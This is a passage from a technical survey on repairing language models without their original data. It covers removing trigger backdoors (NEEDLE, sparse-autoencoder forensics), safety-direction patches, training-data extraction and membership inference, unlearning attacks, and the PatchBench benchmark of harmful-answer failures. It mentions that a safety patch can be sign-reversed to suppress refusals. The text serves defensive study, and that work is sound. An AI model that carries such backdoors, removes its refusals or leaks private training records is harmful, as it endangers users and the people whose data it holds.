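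The average improvement in Qwen's harmful-response rate comes from one backdoored model, whose rate fell by 28.5 points. For the other five Qwen models, the rate changed by between −2.0 and +4.0 points. On Gemma, it rose after every repair, by up to 9.1 points.

The comparison between NEEDLE and trigger-aware fine-tuning, the only competing method that also uses the trigger, depends heavily on the results for the code backdoor. The attack success rate for that backdoor was still 84% to 92% after fine-tuning, but 0% after NEEDLE. However, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 general Alpaca instructions in every test, even though this backdoor responds only to coding requests, and they gave NEEDLE coding prompts. Fine-tuning on coding prompts might have worked much better.

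On the other backdoors, trigger-aware fine-tuning left an ASR of at most 1%, lower on average than NEEDLE's. But using it to remove the refusal backdoors raised the harmful-response rate by 12 to 19 points. It might still be a reasonable choice over NEEDLE for a model that receives few harmful requests.

Kim and colleagues measured what each part of NEEDLE contributes by leaving parts out, using the Gemma model with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger:

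| Version | ASR (%) | Change in harmful-response rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 5.5 | +14.01 |
| Protecting one refusal direction | 2.0 | +11.62 |
| Protecting four, all layers edited at once | 3.0 | +7.10 |
| Protecting four, without correction | 2.0 | +6.70 |
| Full method | 3.0 | +5.83 |

Most of the benefit came from protecting four directions instead of one. The correction was the most complicated step but improved the result by less than a point. Editing all 34 layers did better on both measures, with an attack success rate of zero and a rise of 2.1 points, but capability fell by 4.1% instead of 0.2%.

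The main experiments used backdoors planted with LoRA, which might be easier to isolate than those from ordinary training. In three extra tests with the insult backdoor, NEEDLE lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and 2% on two models backdoored by full fine-tuning, and to 0.5% on a larger, 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

### Backdoors that cause refusals

NEEDLE did worst on the backdoor that makes a model refuse ordinary requests, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen. The direction this backdoor uses is largely a refusal direction, and NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusal directions.

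The more $b$ overlaps with the refusal subspace, the larger the edit must be to remove the backdoor direction while preserving refusal. If $b$ has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the subspace, the length of $u$ is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. For the backdoor in code on Qwen, $c$ averaged 0.17, and protecting refusal makes the edit less than 2% larger than plain removal. For the refusal backdoor, $c$ averaged 0.86, and the edit is about twice as large as plain removal. If $b$ lay entirely inside the subspace, $u$ would be zero and no edit could both remove the backdoor direction and preserve refusal.

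Kim and colleagues estimate $b$ differently for these backdoors, to separate the trigger's effect from refusal as far as possible. They put the same ordinary answer after the prompt with the trigger and after the prompt without it, so that the difference reflects the trigger. Comparing a refusal with a normal answer would mostly measure refusing.

NEEDLE also requires knowing the trigger. Microsoft's scanner might supply it, but nobody has tested NEEDLE on the partial triggers that the scanner often returns. All six backdoors tested had a fixed trigger and a fixed response. Kim and colleagues did not test NEEDLE on backdoors designed to resist this kind of edit, or check whether later fine-tuning restores a removed backdoor.

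### Copying safety from a related model

A company whose fine-tuning damaged a safe model can also take the repair from the model it started with. The simplest way is to average the weights of the two:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, merged a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors with the model from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised the harmful-response rate from zero to 30.1% on one test set and from 1.2% to 38.9% on another. Merging lowered the rates to 0.3% and 4.1% without changing the medical score. The best balance was at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 to 0.6.

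Merging needs no safety data, but results vary. A fine-tuned Gemma 2B improved only from 4.8% to 4.6% on the first test set. Merging also keeps any fault the starting model had.

A task vector is the difference between the weights of two versions of a model. RESTA, an earlier method, uses one to make a fine-tuned model safer. It removes the safety training from an aligned model, subtracts the resulting weights from the original ones, and adds a fraction of the difference to the fine-tuned model. For example, if a weight is 0.5 in the aligned model and 0.3 in the unsafe version, the difference is 0.2, and adding half of it raises the same weight in the fine-tuned model by 0.1.

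### Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, transfer a direction instead of a full set of weights. Their method, SDA, extracts a safety direction $v$ from the aligned model once and applies it to any model fine-tuned from the same base:

$$W'=W+\lambda\,v\,(v^\top W)$$

This is the removal formula with a plus sign and a strength $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.2$, an output component of 3 along $v$ becomes 3.6. SDA amplifies the safety component already in a model's outputs, while ROSI shifts outputs by an amount that doesn't depend on that component. SDA can therefore do little for a model that barely produces the component, and in tests on larger models, the uncensored versions often changed less than others.

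The change to each matrix is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so someone repairing the model can store it as a rank-1 LoRA and remove it if it causes problems. In the main version, each layer has its own direction. Extracting the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single GPU.

Han and Takahashi tested SDA on eight public models related to Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts from 15 test sets. They scored four properties from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. One was the share of harmless requests answered, measured on prompts designed to provoke wrongful refusals. The tests also included RESTA and SafetyLock, which adds a safety direction to the activations while the model runs.

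| Model | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyber misuse | Answers harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Llama 3.2 1B | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Eight related models | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |

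SDA raised the average score by 2.3 points, closing about 55% of the 4.2-point gap to the aligned model. Nearly all of the gain came from better resistance to harmful requests, where the patched models outperformed the aligned one. The largest gap, in general ability, did not shrink. RESTA matched SDA's average, gaining less on harmful requests but avoiding SDA's loss on harmless ones.

SDA lowered the overall scores of three of the eight models by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which the average doesn't show. Part of the problem was the set of harmless prompts used to find the direction. The original set included prompts that tend to provoke wrongful refusals, so the direction pointed away from the model's usual handling of them. For one of the three models, replacing that set with ordinary Alpaca instructions turned a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain.

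A stronger version of the patch had severe side effects. Four models fine-tuned from Qwen3 1.7B gained 26.8 points on cyber misuse, but their score for answering harmless requests fell from 26.3 to 4.6, meaning they refused about 95% of those prompts. The milder version had smaller side effects on the same models and closed about 36% of the gap.

Results were weaker on larger models. SDA closed about 10% of the gap for models based on Llama 3.1 8B. For those based on Qwen3.5 27B, scores with SDA rose 5.6 points on harmful requests but fell 7.6 on harmless ones, and the average fell slightly.

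Differences of a few points are uncertain here. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Scoring the small models with only one of the three judges could turn the gain on harmful requests into a loss. The test prompts also came from the same collections as the prompts used to find the direction.

Anyone who obtains an SDA patch can reverse its sign and use it to suppress refusals. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to release their patches in stages, after a review for misuse.

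### Reusable adapters with a little training

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou et al., 2026) trains a safety adapter once for each model family and adjusts it for each fine-tuned model. It slightly damages the safety of a copy of an aligned model, then trains a LoRA on that copy to restore the aligned model's answers to harmful prompts. The adapter keeps only the LoRA layers that react much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. To repair a new fine-tuned model, the method adds the adapter and trains only one number per layer, which sets how strongly the adapter applies at that layer.

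Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the average harmful-response rate from 32.2% to 39.9%. SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%, while average task accuracy stayed at about 90%. Qwen2.5 7B also gave fewer harmful answers with SafeGene than with three other methods for preserving safety.

The measured rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the judge. The main judge, a classifier called Beaver-dam, marked about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B's answers as harmful. A newer language model judged a sample of 2,400 answers and marked 80 as harmful, or about 3%. SafeGene reduced that number to 11. The adapter helps by both measures, but a company would see a much more urgent need for it from Beaver-dam's results.

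SafeGene requires more data than the other edits in this section. Wang, Kou and colleagues used 3,000 safety examples to build the adapter, then adjusted it for each new model with a few examples from that model's area of use. None of these examples has to come from the original training data. The adapter works only with models of the same architecture. The researchers did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

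### Detecting a trigger is not controlling it

All of these edits depend on finding a direction that causes the behavior, rather than one that is only correlated with it. The two can be hard to tell apart until someone removes the direction and checks whether the behavior changes.

The language-switching backdoors in *LLM Forensics*, mentioned in the previous section, illustrate this. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues examined Gaperon 8B with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large set:

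$$\hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j h_j\,d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a feature's direction, $h_j$ is its strength, and most strengths are zero for any given input. To remove a feature, the researchers set its strength to zero and replaced $x$ with $\hat x$ in the model. They could also add a feature's direction to a prompt without the trigger and check whether the language switched.

Layer 15 had trigger-detecting features in the attention block, the feed-forward block and the residual stream. One attention feature perfectly separated triggered prompts from all others, but removing the selected features from the attention block did not affect the backdoor. Removing features from the residual stream lowered the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%. For German, the share fell from 92% to zero.

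Features in the last layer were misleading in another way, because their activity when the model wrote French reflected a choice that earlier layers had already made. After they were removed, the model wrote French on 77% of triggered prompts, compared with 71% before.

A feature that can stop a behavior may not be able to start it. In a test across all layers, adding a single German feature to ordinary prompts produced German at most 1% of the time. Gaperon's training data contained little German, which may be why one feature was not enough. Searching only for features that can produce the unwanted behavior could therefore miss some that would remove it.

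Kim and colleagues had a similar problem with NEEDLE when they estimated the backdoor direction from only the last token of the prompt, where the model has already read the trigger. Removing that direction from Gemma left the insult backdoor's attack success rate at 100%. Removal worked only when they estimated the direction by averaging over the whole answer.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to approximate the position of someone repairing a model who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what activates it. Removing the best features found in layer 26 lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. These results overstate what such a person could do, because the researchers still used the triggers to choose the features and measure the result.

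## What repair without data reveals about the original data

Many of the repairs described so far start by extracting a substitute for the missing data from the model, such as pictures of traffic signs or requests that a chatbot should refuse. A closer substitute usually makes a better repair, but it can also expose some of the patient records, licensed books or costly human annotations that may have led the developer to withhold the original data. Fang and colleagues counted it as a success that GR-SAP's requests resembled OLMo 2's alignment data more than public safety datasets did, but a developer that wanted to keep its alignment data secret would consider that resemblance a leak.

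### What can leak, and to whom

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chatbot on its doctors' notes, deletes the notes, and later hires a contractor to repair the model. One note was "Maria Keller, 54, admitted on 3 March with chest pain." While sampling from the model, the contractor might see that sentence word for word, or a near copy such as "M. Keller, a woman of 54, came in with chest pain in early March", which shares few exact phrases with the note but reveals almost as much.

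Even if the model never writes about Keller, it may assign her note a slightly higher probability than it would have without training on it. Someone who already has the note can use this to infer that the hospital trained on it. Privacy researchers call this membership inference, and what it reveals can be sensitive. If the hospital used only notes from participants in a drug trial, anyone who learns that Keller's note was among them also learns that she took part.

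| What leaks | Contractor with the original weights | Buyer of the repaired model | Recipient of the generated dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | Can read it in the samples | Can get it if the repaired model still repeats it | Can read it |
| Near copies | Can read them, but can't tell them from inventions | Can get them if the repaired model still produces them | Can read them, but can't tell them from inventions |
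| Membership | Can test any record they already have | Can run the same test, usually with less success | May be able to test records against the dataset |

The last cell may be surprising, since a dataset has no probabilities to query. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) describes an attack on small synthetic datasets that developers condense from real ones. The attack uses only the synthetic data to infer which real records developers condensed, and then tries to reconstruct them. Data sampled from a finished model is further removed from the real records and probably reveals less about them.

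### How much alignment data a language model repeats

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the leak on OLMo 2, whose developer has published its alignment data. That data includes 939,344 question-and-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning. The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter version the opening of its chat template, as *Magpie* does, sampled up to a million continuations, and searched the published pairs for the closest match to each one.

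The result depends on how one measures closeness. Most earlier studies compare characters. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and the similarity score is

$$1-\frac{\text{Lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the texts. "54 inches" and "55 inches" differ in one of nine characters, so they score 0.89. A common rule counts a text as memorized above 0.9, and this pair would already fail.

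Barbero and colleagues instead used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two texts with identical lists have a similarity score of 1. After reading pairs at various scores, they set the threshold for a match at 0.95.

In one pair, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question asking for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A training example contains the same question, with the same correct answer, 5184, as option E. The four wrong options and a few words around the explanation differ. The embedding score is 0.986 and the Levenshtein score is 0.699, so a character comparison would miss a copy that a reader would recognize.

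Character comparison found almost no memorized text in 100,000 samples and, by a conservative estimate, missed at least nine in ten of the examples that embeddings identified. Barbero and colleagues plot the embedding scores but don't state what share passed the threshold. In a smaller test of 1,000 samples, the average best score was 0.892, so the average sample is not a match. The average was 0.857 when they left out the part of the template that opens the user's turn. In one pair that scored 0.90, both questions are about renting a car at $40 a day, but one is for a week with a charge per mile and the other is for six days with insurance and a repair bill.

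Some pairs above the threshold also share less than the word "memorized" suggests. One pair scoring 0.95 consists of two lists of equations to solve, with the same odd phrases between them ("Solve this plz") but no equations in common. A developer may well consider this a leak, because it shows how the company built its training examples. A similar match between patient records would reveal their layout but nothing about any patient. The tenfold undercount is therefore better evidence about leaks of trade secrets than about leaks of personal data.

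They also checked coverage by finding the sample closest to each of the 939,344 training examples, and it was very uneven. OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce an example if similar text had appeared in earlier stages of training, or if the data contained many versions of the same problem. Further sampling can only increase coverage, but a record that appears once and resembles nothing else is the least likely to be reproduced.

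It is odd that the questions come back at all, because supervised fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answers. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A training step of size $\eta$ on the answer $A$ to a question $Q$ changes the log-probability of the question by about

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log P(A\mid Q)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log P(Q)$$

This is positive whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and then learning the answer also makes the question more likely.

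Models trained with reinforcement learning can also leak their training data, even though this training rewards correct answers and never requires the model to reproduce a question. Barbero and colleagues sampled 100,000 texts from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained this way on public mathematics problems, and found some of the problems word for word. The model's probability of generating some problems had risen during training from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$.

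### Training a new model on the extracted data

Barbero and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, which they had filtered with Google's Gemini 2.5. The table compares the resulting model with a copy they fine-tuned on the original data, with scores in percent.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 49.4 | 51.6 |
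| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA (facts) | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP (reading) | 59.5 | 59.2 |

Training on the original data gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 49.7 for the extracted data. Most of the difference comes from IFEval, for which the extracted data probably contained too few examples. The extracted set was also smaller, with 850 million tokens against 1.3 billion. A similar experiment with reinforcement learning used 57,000 extracted problems and produced results close to those from the original data on four mathematics tests.

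These scores show that a competitor could replace much of an expensive dataset by sampling from the model. They don't show how much of the data was copied, since newly invented questions can also train a model well. The result is encouraging for someone trying to repair a model, but none of the eight tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

The method works on open-weight models because the user controls the template. A closed service normally adds the template itself, but this protects the training data only partially. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from popular proprietary models by other means.

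### Inverted faces

The privacy risk of inverting an image classifier depends on what its classes represent. A typical image of a stop sign doesn't identify anyone, but in a classifier that recognizes people, each class is one person, so a typical image of the class is a portrait of that person. Chen and colleagues reconstructed such images to repair a face classifier with FRED.

There is no standard figure for how recognizable faces reconstructed by inverting a model are. According to *LBFTI* (2026), researchers mostly check whether a face-recognition system accepts the reconstruction, but a person comparing an accepted reconstruction with a photograph may still not see a match. *LBFTI* proposes a method that aims to produce faces people can match too, and two measures of how well it does so. Research of this kind usually starts from a face template, the list of numbers that a recognition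 system stores for someone's photograph. A repairer who inverts a classifier starts with only a class label, so results on templates may overstate what a repair would expose.

A model can reveal whether an example was in its training data even when images reconstructed from the model look nothing like that example. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Using Adversarially Perturbed OpenGL Shader Images* (2023) applied DeepInversion to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and produced a recognizable horse, airplane, truck and bird. The same method returned mostly abstract textures from a student distilled on computer-generated patterns, and the paper suggests such distillation as a way to anonymize a model. This comparison only tests what people can see in the images, so it doesn't rule out membership leakage.

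### What remains after distillation

A student model can reveal which examples were in private data it never saw. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested this with teachers and students trained on separate pictures. On average, distillation made membership inference harder, but it gave many of the teacher's training pictures almost no protection. For the least protected 5% of examples, it lowered the accuracy of the inference by less than eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by four points on Texas-100, a dataset of hospital records.

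Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot by looking only at predictions for ten other pictures. Two of these showed birds, and the others had similar red tones. Training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to label red things as birds, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities also becomes more likely to do so.

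Data-free distillation can also reveal which examples were in the teacher's training data, as Zhao and Zhang (2025) found in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* They deliberately mislabeled 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, trained teachers on random halves of them along with the normal data, and distilled students using only generated pictures. By testing the student, they could detect 43.4% of the mislabeled pictures in the teacher's data at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, compared with 100% for a model trained directly on the data.

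In one case, a generated picture looked nothing like the private picture (their structural similarity was 0.17 out of 1), but the teacher's logits for the two had a correlation of nearly 0.999. The student matched those logits and so learned what the teacher had memorized. Backdoors can reach a student in a similar way.

Zhao and Zhang chose mislabeled pictures because models memorize them strongly, so 43.4% is close to a worst case. The worst case is the right one to measure for privacy because an average reveals little about the risk to a person whose record is unusual. The two main risks also fall on different records, since sampling tends to return common, repetitive text, while membership inference works best on outliers.

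In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) split the public Dolly dataset in two. They trained teacher language models on one half, treated as private, and distilled students using prompts from the other. They measured leakage with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a test scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best tests reached AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98 on the teachers. On the students, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method.

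The students also reproduced 11.35% of the examples that their teachers had memorized. This was most common in classification and in questions about a given passage, where the prompt often determines the answer, so some matches may not be due to memory. Both halves of the data came from the same collection, and Jagielski and colleagues found more leakage when the teacher's and student's data were similar. A repairer who distills on unrelated public text should therefore expose less of the original data.

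Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring numbers in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They counted a text as memorized if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. Of a million web texts, their teacher had memorized about 3,300. A smaller model fine-tuned on the same texts memorized about 1,700, while a student of the same size distilled from the teacher on those texts memorized 706. The teacher had memorized 1,955 texts that the smaller fine-tuned model had not, and the student memorized only 18 of those.

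These students trained on the original texts, which a data-free repairer doesn't have, but the 18 texts are a fair measure of what came from the teacher. When the student trained on the teacher's writing instead of its probabilities, the number rose to 50. Mansurov and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, which transferred less through text than through probabilities. The difference may come from the prompts. Borkar and colleagues had the teacher continue the first 50 tokens of each original text, so whenever the teacher continued from memory, the student trained on a copy of the original. A repairer without those openings would prompt the teacher to recite texts less often.

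### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

Unlearning can reveal the record it removes to someone who has the model from both before and after. In the earlier example, a model trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 had the weight 3, their mean. Unlearning the 6 changed the weight to 1.5. Anyone who sees both weights and knows that there were originally three numbers can compute the deleted one as 3 × 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 6.

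Random noise helps more when there is more data. An error of 0.1 in the new weight would shift this estimate by only 0.2. With 1,000 numbers, the same error would shift it by about 100 and make it useless.

The same reasoning applies to somewhat larger models. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reconstructed deleted CIFAR-10 images from the change in a simple linear model's weights. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) studied a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar training example, and found that querying the model before and after deletion can reveal the deleted example completely.

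*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed a similar effect in language models. The researchers fine-tuned two models on text, then repeated the fine-tuning without 10% of it, which is the ideal form of unlearning. They assumed an attacker who knows the first half of each deleted passage and wants the rest. The table shows the percentage of deleted passages whose second half they recovered exactly. In each cell, the first number comes from using only the model before unlearning, and the second from using the versions before and after unlearning together.

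| Dataset | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 10.1 / 22.4 | 38.4 / 43.8 |
| TOFU | 7.0 / 12.0 | 9.3 / 13.3 |
| WMDP | 6.9 / 19.2 | 5.0 / 7.5 |

The new model alone gave between 0.4% and 1.3%, so unlearning worked against anyone who had only that version. For someone with both versions, the deletion exposed more of the text than leaving the model unchanged would have. Having both helped less when the old model had memorized the text heavily, because most of what could be recovered was already available from the old model alone. Knowing half of a passage helps an attacker considerably, and recovery from less would be harder.

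A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the original and repaired versions will often both be available. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, says that comparing more versions reveals more about the changed data. That is a drawback of publishing a new model after every deletion request.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that simple tools can show what a narrow fine-tuning dataset was about by comparing a model's activations before and after training. If a company fine-tunes away a fault and publishes the resulting model, others may be able to identify the fault and look for it in unrepaired copies.

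### Defenses and their costs

Differential privacy is the only one of the usual defenses that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models, a training method $M$ must satisfy

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

though most practical versions allow a small additional probability of failure. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including someone's record makes any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. Training usually achieves this by limiting the size of each record's gradient and adding random noise.

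Zhao and Zhang compared this approach with data-free distillation on the mislabeled CIFAR-10 pictures. Training time is relative to ordinary training.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Mislabeled pictures detected (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Data-free distillation | 92.1 | 43.4 | 2.9 |
| Differentially private, less noise | 90.4 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| Differentially private, more noise | 83.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

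Giving up less than two points of accuracy compared with data-free distillation cut detection by more than three quarters. Near-complete protection cost nine points.

A repairer can't add differential privacy to a finished model, because it has to limit the influence of the private records while a method is using them. If the developer trained with differential privacy, the guarantee carries over to everything anyone later samples or distills from the model. Otherwise, a data holder could apply it while distilling the model, as in *Privacy-Preserving Student Learning with Differentially Private Data-Free Distillation* (2024). Given Zhao and Zhang's results, the formal guarantee is a better reason to trust that method than the paper's other argument, that its synthetic pictures are safe because people can't recognize them.

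If the original data still exists, its holder can run the repair and keep the data, the old weights and any generated examples in-house. This avoids involving a contractor, but the repaired model can still leak the records used to repair it. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson et al., 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them. The teacher sees a confidential reference answer that the student never sees.

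Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or code, the membership test reached an average AUC of 0.875. The best earlier test for each student averaged 0.614, because those tests mostly measured the probability the student assigned to the reference answer, which this kind of training barely changes. Hiding the student's probabilities gave only partial protection, since a text-only version of the test still scored between 0.66 and 0.85. The tester needs a lot to begin with, including the record itself, the teacher, the training settings and similar data for training comparison models.

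Lu and colleagues also measured the trade-off in protection. Each cell gives the improvement from distillation in percentage points, followed by the AUC of the membership test, for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training method | Mathematics | Medical questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 5.00 / 0.92 | 3.98 / 0.97 | 0.57 / 0.85 |
| LoRA | 2.50 / 0.65 | 2.46 / 0.79 | 0.14 / 0.66 |
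| LoRA with differential privacy | 1.67 / 0.49 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.51 |

With differential privacy, the test did no better than guessing, but the medical model gained almost nothing from training. The formal guarantee was also weak, because at the setting used, $\varepsilon\approx8$, including a record could in theory make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. The low scores show only that this test failed, and a stronger one might do better.

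A data holder could instead give the repairer a small synthetic dataset made from the real one. Zhao and Zhang tested MTT, a method that starts from real pictures and adjusts them. Membership tests on models trained with the adjusted pictures detected only 1.5% of the mislabeled pictures, but the adjusted pictures still looked almost exactly like the private ones, so anyone who received them could see what the private ones showed. Starting from unrelated pictures avoided this but lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 80.4%. Because the membership test can miss such a resemblance, a data holder should also inspect the synthetic pictures.

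Removing risky examples before training can prevent most verbatim copying. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 texts that their student model had memorized and repeated the distillation, the new student memorized only four. A simple classifier can also identify such texts in advance. Using only the teacher's perplexity and how well each text compresses, it found all the memorized texts in its test set, with very few false positives.

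A repairer could try the same two measures on generated text, though Borkar and colleagues tested them only on real training examples. GR-SAP already filters by perplexity, but for a different reason. Near copies are harder to filter because someone has to compare them with the originals. A data holder could make that comparison for the repairer, and should use embeddings because a character comparison would miss pairs like the one about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. A strict filter may also remove the examples that make the generated data useful. Filtering out copies also doesn't prevent membership inference, which doesn't require a copy.

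Deleting the generated dataset after the repair prevents it from spreading, and little is lost if the dataset is as quick to regenerate as GR-SAP's. But nobody can then inspect the dataset if the repair turns out to be faulty, and whatever the repaired model learned from the data stays in its weights.

### If the repairer could extract the data anyway

One reply to these concerns is that anyone with the weights could extract the data without repairing anything. Jagielski and colleagues support this with the data processing inequality. A student model is computed from its teacher and data unrelated to the teacher's private records, so it can't contain more information about those records than the teacher does. The same holds for samples drawn from the model, images reconstructed by inverting it, and edited versions of its weights. If a model is already public and the repairer uses nothing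 private, the repair creates no new information about the training data.

Repair without the original data can still make existing information about that data easier to find. Jagielski and colleagues had more success testing a student model for this information than testing the teacher's predictions, even though the student learned only from those predictions and can't contain more information than they do. A generated dataset is a more practical example, because someone who receives it finished and filtered only has to read it, whereas extracting alignment data from OLMo 2 took up to a million samples and a way to search them.

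The reply also holds only if everyone concerned has the original weights. The hospital's contractor has them, but a company that later buys the repaired chatbot does not, nor does someone who downloads the generated notes. Even a weakened leak would give them new information about the original data.

Unlearning is an exception to the argument itself, because a deletion request adds information that the old weights don't contain. The old model may hold traces of a million records without indicating which one somebody wanted removed, but the difference between the old and new versions does indicate it.

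## Testing a repaired model without its training data

A repairer has to show that the fault and its close variants are gone, that harmless requests still work, and that nothing else got worse. Suppose the medical assistant from the first section once gave a user instructions for making a nerve agent. After the repair, it should refuse that request, even when the request is in Spanish or has spelling mistakes. It should still tell a doctor how to treat nerve agent poisoning, and it should answer exam questions as well as before.

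The original data would make most of this easier to check. For a backdoor, it would supply the trigger to test. Examples set aside from training would show whether ordinary behavior has changed. Without them, a repairer can still measure the KL divergence between old and new outputs, as Kim and colleagues did for NEEDLE, but only on prompts they choose themselves. For unlearning, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the deleted data as the ideal comparison, but producing that model requires the rest of the data. The check on harmless requests is least affected, because anyone who knows the fault can write harmless requests that resemble it.

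### PatchBench

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) test how precise a repair is around a known failure. They collected only actual failures, because a prompt that the model already refuses leaves nothing to fix. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates, malformed prompts and prompts with no clear harmful intent. They then ran all the remaining prompts through eight open-weight models, always selecting the most likely next token to avoid randomness.

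WildGuard, the safety classifier used in GR-SAP, picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. A language model then compared these answers in pairs, at least 50 times each, to rank them by harmfulness. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, which gave 400 failures in total. About 39% concern weapons, 36% cyberattacks, and the rest other crimes such as fraud. Because the selection favors blatant failures, the results may not apply to subtle ones.

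For each failure, another language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, one translation each into French and Spanish, three with changed punctuation, one with upper and lower case swapped, and three with spelling or grammar mistakes. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the structure of the original prompt, and five reuse its alarming words. For example, one failure is a request for five ways to silence a pistol with everyday materials. A harmless prompt with the same structure might be a request for five ways to quiet a squeaky door, and one with the same words might be a question about which countries allow silencers.

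The four repairs tested were all kinds of activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights. AST adds a refusal direction on every prompt. CAST adds it only if the prompt's activations resemble those of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer computes what to add from the activations, using a matrix fitted to add almost nothing on harmless prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the refusal direction for each prompt and adds a second direction to counteract it on harmless ones.

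The first number in each cell below is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, counting the original failure and its 19 variants. The second is the percentage of harmless prompts that it refused.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.9 / 1.4 | 67.8 / 0.8 | 68.8 / 2.9 | 81.8 / 1.2 | 69.6 / 1.6 |
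| AlphaSteer | 7.5 / 5.8 | 26.8 / 4.2 | 12.3 / 26.2 | 34.2 / 5.2 | 20.2 / 10.3 |
| AdaSteer | 12.1 / 15.6 | 22.8 / 4.0 | 11.5 / 34.7 | 12.4 / 13.3 | 14.7 / 16.9 |
| AST | 4.4 / 33.2 | 10.1 / 36.8 | 11.6 / 52.2 | 12.9 / 71.6 | 9.8 / 48.5 |
| CAST | 17.5 / 17.6 | 32.5 / 8.6 | 18.5 / 29.2 | 41.5 / 23.2 | 27.5 / 19.7 |

The unrepaired models refused between 18% and 40% of the reworded harmful prompts, although every original prompt had produced a harmful answer. Someone who tries two or three rewordings of a known failure could therefore get only refusals from an unrepaired model.

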